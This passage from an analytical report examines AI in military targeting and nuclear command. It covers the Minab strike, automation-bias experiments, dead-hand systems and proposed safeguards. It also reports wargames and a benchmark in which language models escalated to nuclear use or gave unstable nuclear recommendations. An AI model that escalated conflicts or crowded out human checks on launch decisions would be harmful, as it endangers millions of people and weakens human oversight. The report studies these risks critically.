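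It is not known how much weight Maven's recommendation carried, whether planners would have chosen the site without it, or how long anyone spent looking at it. Klare reports a preliminary assessment that the site was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He also cites officials who told *The New York Times* in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. RUSI also attributes the strike to human error but considers it almost certain that AI tools played some part in preparing it. These accounts are compatible, because the record was wrong before anyone put it into Maven, and the rush left fewer chances to notice the error. A longer review would have helped only if the reviewers had looked beyond the database, at a recent picture or at the analyst's note from 2019.

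Reports of the number of dead differ:

- A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gives more than 165.
- Iran says at least 168, a figure that also appears in a UN communication from July.
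- Klare gives more than 170, and RUSI nearly 200.

An Iranian representative said that searchers never found some of the bodies (UA.News, *Iranian diplomat says US has not apologized for Minab school strike*), which may explain part of the difference. In the first week, a panel of UN experts cited reports of more than 160 dead children (TimesLIVE, 2026), but the mission later counted fewer.

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In an exchange posted by Rupar (2026), Hegseth said on 20 October that the investigation was still going on.

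More targets mean more such mistakes unless the records improve. If one record in 1,000 were wrong in this way and nobody caught the errors, a list of 1,000 targets would contain one such site on average, and a list of 13,000 would contain 13. A force that strikes ten times as many targets needs one-tenth the error rate to make the same number of mistakes.

### Gaza and Ukraine

Israel and Ukraine also use AI for the early steps of targeting. *The New York Times* has reported that Israel used it to help identify potential targets in Gaza, and the Israeli military describes its information systems as "merely tools for analysts", according to Chatham House. In Ukraine, both sides use AI to process data and select targets. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month.

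The Ukrainian work involves searching live video for targets that may soon move, while American planners could list fixed sites before the Iran war began. Officials in both cases describe software that helps people who remain in charge, but they don't say how long those people spend checking.

### How a fast war could lead to a nuclear decision

In a war with a nuclear-armed country, the first danger is that early strikes hit the systems or people that control its nuclear weapons. There is good evidence that the United States attacks command-and-control targets early when it can. They made up about 15% of the targets on the White House's list. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the campaign against Iran killed the country's supreme leader and much of the security cabinet and the Guard's command. Klare writes that commanders can ask the software for lists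 of missile batteries, communications nodes or senior commanders, ranked by importance. Some Russian missile batteries would have nuclear roles, since SIPRI notes that Russia's Iskander launchers can fire either nuclear or conventional missiles.

The entanglement argument, applied to a faster attack, suggests that a nuclear power would treat such strikes as an attempt to disarm it, but this is an inference. Planners could exclude nuclear sites from the target list, but the exclusions would be only as reliable as the records behind them. The American database listed a school as a military site for years. Similarly, a depot that had recently received nuclear warheads could stay listed as an ordinary depot, although there is no public case of this.

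AI might also help an attacker find mobile missile launchers, which survive mainly by moving and hiding. Destroying them before they fire is a form of counterforce. The United States appears to want this ability. A Pentagon review during Trump's first term made attacks on missiles before launch part of missile defence, which Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists called "a kinetic version of left of launch". Rhombus Power, an American AI company, reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for a government client. Shanahan thinks it is especially destabilising for countries to use AI to watch each other's nuclear forces continuously.

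To see what speed could change, suppose a country has 20 launchers, each of which stays at a site for an hour before moving. An attacker spots each launcher at a random moment during its stay, and any weapon that arrives before the launcher moves destroys it.

| Minutes from detection to impact | Chance of hitting a launcher before it moves | Launchers expected to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 17 |
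| 30 | 50% | 10 |
| 10 | 83% | 3 |

Cutting the delay from 50 minutes to 10 would be disastrous for the defender, though the attacker would still have less than a 3% chance of destroying all 20 launchers. The assumptions also favour the attacker. If the attacker spotted only half the launchers, about 12 would survive even with a 10-minute delay. The delay includes the weapon's flight time, which targeting software cannot shorten. A cruise missile that takes half an hour to arrive will usually miss a launcher that moves after 20 minutes, unless someone can redirect the missile in flight.

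The Iran war adds little evidence on this point, because the White House categories that Klare lists do not include mobile launchers. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) reports that in November Trump was considering new strikes to disrupt the rebuilding of Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. If so, he believed that thousands of strikes had not ended those programmes.

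Leaders may fear for their arsenal even if most of it is safe. SIPRI thinks the risk grows if AI makes an attack seem more likely to succeed, either to the country planning it or to its opponent. An unsourced claim of a tenfold increase could have that effect on a foreign planner who couldn't check it. This is conjecture, since no government has said publicly that the Iran war made it doubt its nuclear forces.

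SIPRI also says that a country losing a conventional war might use nuclear weapons to stop an offensive or press its enemy into ending the war, even if it did not fear for its arsenal. In a faster conventional war, it could face that choice sooner. Russia and the United States both have documented policies that reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first, including against some non-nuclear threats. No government has ever acted on such a policy because it was losing a conventional war, and Lindsay's objection that a worsening position is a reason to negotiate also applies here.

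A fast war may leave too little time to negotiate. During the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy rejected advice to bomb the Soviet missiles and used a naval blockade and private contacts instead. Bombing at the average pace reported for Iran would strike more than 4,000 targets in 13 days.

Minab gives some idea of how long a government can take to explain a mistake. Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Yet on 14 July Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. If a stray missile had hit a nuclear base in Russia or China, Washington would have needed to explain itself the same day. But the military seems to have learned the truth about Minab quickly, and the delay was in admitting it, so slower targeting would not have led to an earlier admission. A president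 could also explain a mistake to a rival privately much sooner than publicly. There is no evidence that the pace of the bombing prevented talks with Iran.

### Why the war may be a poor guide

Iran is not among the nine nuclear-armed states that SIPRI lists, so it could not answer the loss of its leaders with a nuclear strike. The war therefore did not test whether a nuclear-armed country would. American planners may also have been readier to attack Iran's leadership and missile forces because it had no nuclear weapons. The figures from Iran are evidence of what the United States can do to a weaker opponent, but it might choose fewer targets and leave longer pauses against a nuclear power such as Russia or China.

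The war in Ukraine is a somewhat closer test. It has been long, both sides use AI to select targets, and Russia has nuclear weapons but has not used them. But Ukraine cannot destroy Russia's arsenal, so Russian leaders have had little reason to fear losing it.

Human approval may also limit the pace. CSIS writes that analysts still have to validate the labels AI produces, and Cooper said that people decide what to shoot and when. If a commander must approve every strike, the campaign cannot move faster than commanders are willing to go. This protection depends on their willingness to refuse. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, who worries that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could make approval a formality. The share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected would be useful evidence, but the Pentagon has not published it.

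Better information can also prevent mistakes, including nuclear ones. A program that compared the database with recent satellite pictures might have caught the error at Minab. Rhombus Power told *Politico* that its software had helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that could have looked like preparation for nuclear use but was not. However, the company was describing its own product, and neither country has publicly confirmed its account.

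The New Republic reports that Rhombus's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That 78% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. For example, a program that predicted "no nuclear attack" every day would have a perfect record so far but would be useless as a warning. More informative measures would be how often the software correctly identified harmless activity that experienced analysts had mistaken for preparations to attack, and how often it classified real preparations as harmless.

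## Human judgement and delegation when time is short

A commander who approves every target on a list is in charge of the strikes, but may have little chance of noticing that one of the targets is a school. Nuclear decisions raise the same problem with much higher stakes. A government can truthfully promise that a person will give the order, yet leave that person unable to do much except agree.

### What human control requires

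A decision to use nuclear weapons is under human control if it meets three conditions:

- Action: the weapons do not launch unless a particular person orders it at the time.
- Refusal: that person, or someone else whose cooperation the launch requires, can stop it by saying no.
- Informed disagreement: at least one person who can refuse also has enough time, and enough information from outside the system that recommends the launch, to find out that the recommendation is wrong.

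In 1983, Stanislav Petrov had grounds to doubt his satellite computer's warning because ground radars had not confirmed it. An officer who had only the computer could still have rejected the warning, but only on a hunch.

In the half-hour missile attack described earlier, the president has about 18 minutes to decide. In this example, software has combined the satellite data, radar tracks and intelligence reports into one written assessment that puts the chance of a real attack at 95%. No missiles are launched unless the president gives the order, so the action condition holds. The refusal condition also holds, but it depends almost entirely on the president, because advisers cannot overrule the order and any two of a squadron's five crews can launch its missiles.

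Informed disagreement is less certain. Suppose the assessment is wrong, and each of four people on the call has an independent source that gives them a 30% chance of discovering the error. The chance that at least one of them discovers it is about 76%. If all four have only the assessment, and nothing in it reveals the error, the chance is zero however many people join the call.

One way to test whether software controls a launch decision is to imagine changing only its assessment. If the president would launch whenever the software reported an attack and wait whenever it did not, the software's output would determine the decision, even though a person gave the order.

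The same software and rules could leave the president in control during one attack but not another. During an intercontinental attack, a president could spend five minutes having specialists check the raw sensor data and then disagree in an informed way. A ten-minute submarine attack would not leave time for that check.

### How readily people accept a machine's advice

People can trust software too much or too little. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output when it deserves more trust than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn,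 Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By its account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew did not believe it.

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment on automation bias with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst. The adviser was described as having completed extensive testing and training or as still going through it. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

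Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice would have contradicted their answers only about half the time, so if they changed them only when it did, they changed them in nearly half of the disagreements.

Much of this may have been sensible. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The result therefore shows how easily advice sways people who are unsure, which is not quite the same as automation bias.

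Horowitz and Kahn also measured how much participants knew about AI and how much they had used it. They estimated that people with the least background would change their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. This rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them aware of its limits. The 16% estimate is the least certain, because only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

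Soldiers might behave differently from the public. In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds, against 23% for the public. (The paper also gives the rates as 6.5% and 11.6%, which have about the same ratio.) The cadets responded to the adviser roughly as careful users should. They were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had completed its testing, but whether the adviser was a person or a program made little difference.

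Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, so they had less reason to defer to anyone. They also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed it.

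Neither experiment closely resembles a nuclear decision. Participants faced no consequences, and in the easier rounds they could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. A president warned of a missile could not check the warning by looking. If people sometimes defer to advice they can check, they will probably do so more often when they cannot check it, but the experiments did not test this on leaders.

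More accurate software could also make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. American warning crews have had plenty of practice at rejecting false alarms. If AI filtered out most of these first, the crews would get much less practice at doubting the alarms that still reached them.

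### A missile warning in virtual reality

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, IFSH, built The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays the American president. Early-warning systems report missiles heading for the United States. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the president has 15 minutes to choose a response, and the available retaliatory strikes would kill between 5 and 45 million people.

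Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security reports that Weiner and Kütt collected data from September to December 2021. They recruited Princeton students and people who worked on policy in Washington. Kütt said most participants chose to escalate and hardly any held back from responding, according to ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, which reproduces a *Guardian* reporter's account of taking part. Weiner said participants felt they were making decisions under uncertainty.

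The project consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations. In a summary published by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the researchers conclude that the results cast doubt on how rationally any president would decide when facing an incoming strike. But American plans assume that the president will weigh the consequences of each option.

However, choosing to retaliate is not necessarily irrational, since a president might believe the warning and think that a threat to retaliate has to be carried out. The simulation also offered three strike options, and some participants may have felt they were expected to pick one. Showing that haste caused their choices would require comparing these participants with people who had hours to decide. The participants were also students and policy staff rather than presidents, though a new president might have little more practice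 at this than they had.

*Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) is more useful for seeing what people ask about and rely on when time is short. Weiner and Kütt gave other researchers access to transcripts of what participants did and of interviews with them afterwards.

### Language models as leaders

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. Most of the models escalated conflicts, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers found no reliable pattern in when the models escalated.

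In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and population.

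The models played 21 games. In 95% of them, at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. This level also covers everything higher on the list, such as threats to destroy cities, so the share of games in which a side actually used a nuclear weapon may have been a little lower. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be as little as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

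Models reached the highest option, all-out nuclear war, three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower option and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. One of those lower options was still a campaign of several nuclear strikes.

GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. With one, the share of games in which it reached the level of nuclear use rose from 17% to 100%, and its win rate from 0% to 75%. Payne therefore argues that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another.

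The deadline was a number of turns, between 12 and 20, and the models went through the same steps in every turn, so this is not evidence about decisions made with only minutes to think. The deadline instead meant that a losing side would soon run out of chances to recover. Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadline cannot be fully separated from the effect of the story, because the games with deadlines also had different stories from those without.

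The results also depend heavily on the rules and the prompts. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Conceding therefore usually meant losing territory, and the game offered little reward for avoiding a war. Threats to destroy cities gained much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the prompt told the models that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another it told them to consider all options because defeat would destroy the regime. The prompts also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, so some of the erratic play may have come from models following that description.

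Payne had each model play both sides. The three models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules do not explain everything, but they could explain much of the overall level of escalation. Payne ran only 21 games, and no people played the same game for comparison. In the cyber wargame described earlier, about 9% of human teams used nuclear weapons, but that game had different rules and far fewer turns.

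### Language models as advisers

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend a course of action instead of playing a leader. The benchmark has 151 scenarios, and 76 of them concern a crisis or war. In these, the model advises a real nuclear-armed state and has five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. The researchers asked eight American and Chinese models every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

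Of the models, Baidu's ERNIE chose one of the two nuclear options least often, in 8% of its answers, and Zhipu's GLM most often, in 23%. Nearly all of these choices were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude never did.

The answers were also unstable. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. This could matter in a headquarters where several people use the same model. If the model had a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time, and five officers asked it separately, there would be a 67% chance that at least one received that advice. An officer who already favoured a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one.

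Some of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The researchers set it to 1, which allows a good deal of variation. A lower setting would make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily better.

The recommendations depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear options was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues note that this gap could partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy. The share rose significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when the scenario included added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike.

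People's answers also depend on the question. In a 2017 study described in Scientific American, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked people whether they would approve a nuclear strike on Iran to save 20,000 American soldiers. About 56% approved if it would kill 100,000 Iranians, and 48% if it would kill two million. The respondents were members of the public, and the question differed from those in the benchmark, but the results are a reason not to assume that people would always be more reluctant than models.

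GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and the benchmark. It reached the level of nuclear use in 64% of its games, but every model in the benchmark recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of whole games and the second is a share of single answers. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so even a 2% chance in each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28% of games. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences in the rules and scenarios, and the difference between playing a leader and advising one.

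A model playing a leader has a character, an opponent and a game to win, and its choice takes effect at once, but a model that advises can affect events only through the person who reads its answer. That person may ignore a reckless recommendation, or may never see a cautious option because the model left it out. The benchmark does not measure how a model's advice affects the person's decision, and Jensen and colleagues list studies of people working with models as future research. It also has no expert answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether a model's advice is worse than a human adviser's. When the researchers added "none of the above" to some crisis questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, often to combine several options or attach conditions.

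### Does it matter if no state would let a model decide?

A sceptic can answer that this is irrelevant because no government plans to let a language model decide on nuclear war. Payne agrees that no one proposes it, and most nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control. If so, a model destroying the world in a game is weak evidence about the risk of a real launch.

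This is a good answer to anyone who treats the games as forecasts. It covers the action condition and probably refusal, but not informed disagreement, because a government could keep its promise and still give the president an assessment that nobody has time to check. Payne expects AI to be used increasingly for choosing targets, assessing escalation and communicating in a crisis, though perhaps not for the launch decision itself.

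There is no public evidence that a language model writes assessments for any nuclear leader. Even if one did, staff might check its assessments hours before a crisis reached the president. The experiments still give reasons to test such a system before using it.

### Delegating the decision in advance

Leaders who fear they will have no time to decide, or will die first, may arrange for someone or something else to act for them. In the virtual-reality simulation, the *Guardian*'s reporter was advised to delegate launch authority to the vice president in case he himself was killed.

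The Soviet Union went further with a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the top leadership, it automatically passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official who operated the system. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike had killed the country's leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous because the machine transferred the authority but a person still had to use that authority. Little is publicly known about the system, and it is unclear how much of it Russia still operates.

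In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needed its own dead hand to deter a nuclear attack on Washington. The table compares arrangements, including the letters that British prime ministers write for submarine captains.

| Arrangement | Who gives the order | Who can refuse | Who could find out that it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| President with several independent sources | President | President | President or advisers, if they have time |
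| President with one AI-written assessment | President | President | Probably nobody |
| Perimeter, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it | Official operating the system | The same official | The official, if outside information still arrives |
| British letter to a submarine | Prime minister, in advance | Captain and crew | Captain and crew, who can wait and listen |
| Fully automatic retaliation | Nobody at the time | Anyone who can switch it off | Nobody, unless it leaves time to intervene |

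With fully automatic retaliation, a leader makes the decision to retaliate when switching the system on. The leader may have weeks to think, but must decide how to respond to an attack that has not happened, without knowing who will launch it or why. A British prime minister is in the same position when writing the letter of last resort, but the submarine's crew can still judge whether the circumstances fit. The crew also has no reason to hurry, because an attack on Britain does not threaten a submarine hidden at sea.

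Delegation can also give a leader more time. A president who is sure that retaliation will follow a real attack has less need to launch on warning, and can wait to see whether the warning is false. This is the best argument for a system like Perimeter, but it applies only if the system waits for nuclear explosions before acting. A system that launched in response to a missile warning would keep the same deadline and remove the person who might have doubted the warning.

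### Are automated threats more believable?

Schwartz and Horowitz worry more about a state using automation to coerce other states than about a defensive dead hand. Suppose Russia invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries with nuclear attack if they helped Estonia. NATO's leaders might doubt that a Russian leader would carry out the threat, because NATO could retaliate with its own nuclear weapons and destroy Russia. A threat that a computer would carry out automatically might be easier to believe, because no one would have to make a suicidal decision at the last moment.

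Schwartz and Horowitz put a scenario like this to members of the British parliament and the public. Respondents found the automated threat more credible and were more willing to back down when they faced it. Schwartz and Horowitz call such systems incredibly dangerous, but conclude that states may be tempted to build them.

The survey is evidence of how people react once they accept that a threat is automated. A real government would first have to convince its opponent that it is. Showing the opponent the software might reveal how to disable it, and the opponent could never be sure there was no hidden off switch. If the opponent assumed there was a switch, the threat would be little better than an ordinary one. Real politicians would also have intelligence reports, allies and time to look for a way around the threat, and a survey cannot easily reproduce these conditions.

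A threat to respond if NATO intervenes is also harder to automate than retaliation for a nuclear attack. A nuclear explosion is hard to confuse with anything else, but it could be difficult for software to decide whether NATO had "intervened" if an aid convoy crossed the border or a few volunteers joined the fighting.

### Deterrence against false alarms

The argument for automated retaliation is that an enemy might attack if it thought it could kill the leadership before anyone ordered retaliation. If retaliation were certain, the enemy would have nothing to gain. The argument holds only if some enemy seriously hopes to escape retaliation, automation would remove that hope, and the enemy knows about the system.

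The first of these does not fit the United States well, because an enemy that killed the president would still have to expect that a successor could order American submarines to fire. Automation would be more useful to a country with few weapons and a single command centre.

The objection is that an automatic system might launch by mistake. The two risks can be compared directly. Automation reduces the chance of nuclear war only if

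a × d > f

where a is the yearly chance of a deliberate attack without the system, d is the share of those attacks that the system would deter, and f is the yearly chance that it launches by mistake. Suppose a is 1 in 1,000 and the system would deter half of the attacks. It would then have to launch by mistake less than once in 2,000 years. To be 95% confident of this from experience alone, a government would need to run the system for about 6,000 years without a mistaken launch.

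This leaves out a possible benefit of a system that waits for explosions. If the system persuaded leaders to stop relying on launch on warning, it would also prevent some of the mistaken launches that people might make, and that reduction belongs on the left-hand side. But leaders would have to trust the system enough to wait.

Requiring two signals also helps. Suppose false reports of nuclear explosions occur once a century, accidental loss of contact with the leadership occurs once a decade, and each lasts an hour. If the two are unrelated, they will overlap about once in four million years. But they may have a common cause, such as an intruder or an equipment failure that affects both systems. If one loss of contact in 1,000 came with a false report of explosions, the two would coincide about once in 10,000 years.

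Some mistakes would involve no false signals. If terrorists set off a nuclear bomb in a capital, the sensors would correctly report an explosion, and contact with the leadership might be lost. A fully automatic system could then retaliate against a country that had done nothing. A person operating a system like Perimeter could at least wonder why there had been only one explosion.

An automated nuclear threat is more believable when people cannot easily stop the launch, because an enemy may otherwise hope that they will. But this also makes it hard for anyone to intervene when the system is wrong.

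## Which measures address which danger

A rule that only people may order a nuclear launch would not stop a president misled by false data from ordering one. Other measures act earlier, by making false data harder to plant, intrusions easier to explain, or deadlines less pressing. The table lists the main proposals and how well a rival could verify that a government was following them.

| Measure | Failure it could prevent | Could a rival check it? |
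|---|---|---|
| Promise of human control | A launch that no person ordered | Hardly at all |
| Fail-safe review | Faults and weak points that the owner can fix | Only that it took place |
| Independent warning channels | A forged attack that looks consistent | Not needed |
| Separate nuclear networks | A conventional attack that also damages nuclear command | Partly |
| Pledge not to intrude | Sabotage, and spying mistaken for it | Only by catching an intruder |
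| Crisis channel | A misunderstanding that lasts long enough to cause a response | By using it |
| No launch on warning | A launch in response to a false alarm | No |
| Lower alert levels | The same, and a quick unauthorised launch | Partly, with inspections |

### Promises of human control

The 2022 American commitment requires human involvement in actions that inform a nuclear decision and in those that carry it out. The United States, Britain and France made almost the same promise in a United Nations working paper that year. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. The first draft of an American declaration on military AI repeated the promise, but the final version left out nuclear weapons.

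In the best-known pledge, made in Peru on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording would allow software to filter the satellite data, write the assessment and rank the options, provided that a person made the choice. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the pledge as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much bigger concession.

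Even this statement was hard to get. People who attended talks in Switzerland earlier that year said Chinese officials had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts who had argued for such a statement, consider it a valuable first step. Messmer wants all nuclear-armed states to join the statement, or at least to make the same promise separately.

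The following month, Congress wrote its own version into Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025. Under this statement of policy, AI should not weaken three nuclear safeguards: the proper working of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the requirement that people take deliberate action to carry out the president's decision. The second safeguard goes beyond the Biden–Xi statement because it concerns forged orders. Section 1638 does not cover the warning and advice that lead a president to a decision.

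On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole, including any that contain AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The preamble mentions shorter response times, automation bias and misleading output, but the resolution makes no specific demand about any of them.

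The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained. (Some accounts give the November committee vote instead, which was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions.)

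Britain and France therefore voted against a text that cites their own promise. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American objection to "centralized control over a critical technology", but the US delegation was objecting to a companion resolution on military AI in general. The nuclear powers may have disliked the preamble's statement that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee against their use, or the demand for oversight of whole command systems, but this is a guess. In any case, General Assembly resolutions do not bind states.

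After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That wording would presumably allow a commander to approve 1,000 targets with one click. In the vaguer Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

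On 4 December the 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). Five of them belong to the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports.

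Governments give up little by promising to leave the launch decision to people, because none is known to want a machine to make it. A public promise might still ease rivals' fears, and Shanahan argues that the mere belief that a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilising. But outsiders cannot verify such a promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but they could not easily tell whether software requires a person's approval, and its owner could change that with an update.

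The promises also leave out most of what shapes a decision. Human control requires someone who could find out that a recommendation is wrong. Only the American, British and French wording covers the information behind a decision, and it commits those states to involving people but not to giving them enough time or an independent source. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know that AI has influenced what they are told, since it could enter through a conventional weapons system or an analyst's chatbot. He would at least require staff to disclose any use of generative AI (software that writes text or makes images) in assessments that support nuclear options. This would take little effort, but staff can only disclose what they know, and a figure may have passed through several offices before it reaches them.

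### Fail-safe reviews and testing

A fail-safe review is a regular, independent examination of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams argues that every nuclear-armed country needs one that takes account of AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that people made the important judgements, and that tests could show whether a technology worked. She thinks AI may undermine all three. She adds that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

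A review can address more dangers than a promise of human control can. It could find a route for intruders, a hidden fault, or a place where a model's output reaches the president without being labelled as such. A government needs no other country's agreement to find and fix a weakness like the naval transmitter flaw that Bruce Blair described.

Few people object to such reviews in principle, but they are hard to do well. The reviewers need access to some of a country's most secret systems, and the government can publish little of what they find. For example, outsiders still don't know what the American review after the 2010 missile outage found. So a review may make weapons safer without reassuring outsiders.

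A review's results also go out of date. Suppose reviewers examine a system every five years and engineers update its software every month. If each update has a 1-in-1,000 chance of introducing a serious flaw, the chance of at least one before the next review is about 6%. AI components therefore need testing whenever they change. Shanahan recommends aggressive testing by people who play the enemy, and accepts that a ban may be right for some uses.

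According to Scharre and Depp, AI in nuclear operations is not currently a priority for the Pentagon, but work continues on using it to defend NC3 against hackers. A program that detected an intruder and disconnected the infected machines could stop false data from spreading. If it mistook a burst of radar traffic for an intrusion, though, it might cut off a genuine warning. Testers would need to run it on a copy of the network with plenty of unusual but harmless traffic, like the traffic from a military exercise.

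### More warning channels and separate networks

Independent warning channels make it harder to fake an attack that looks the same on more than one sensor. In the earlier example, an intruder produced about 100 forged double alarms in 10 million occasions. If each sensor also sent its original data to every command post over a separate, encrypted link, and this made a forged double alarm 100 times less likely, the intruder would produce about one. But leaders would have better reason to believe a double alarm, so a successful forgery would be more dangerous.

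The links, equipment and crews cost money, but a government can add them without a treaty. It also gains if its rival does the same, since neither wants the other to detect missiles that aren't there. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to share launch data at a joint centre in Moscow, but the centre never opened.

Separating nuclear from conventional networks addresses entanglement, in which an attack on a shared satellite is also an attack on nuclear command. The United States is separating some of its networks. Its current protected communications satellites carry both nuclear and battlefield messages, and the Space Force plans to use separate satellites for each.

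The objection about cost is partly about resilience. Suppose two missions share six satellites, and each mission needs three working satellites. If the country instead gives each mission four satellites of its own, it pays for eight rather than six, and an enemy can stop a mission by destroying two satellites rather than four.

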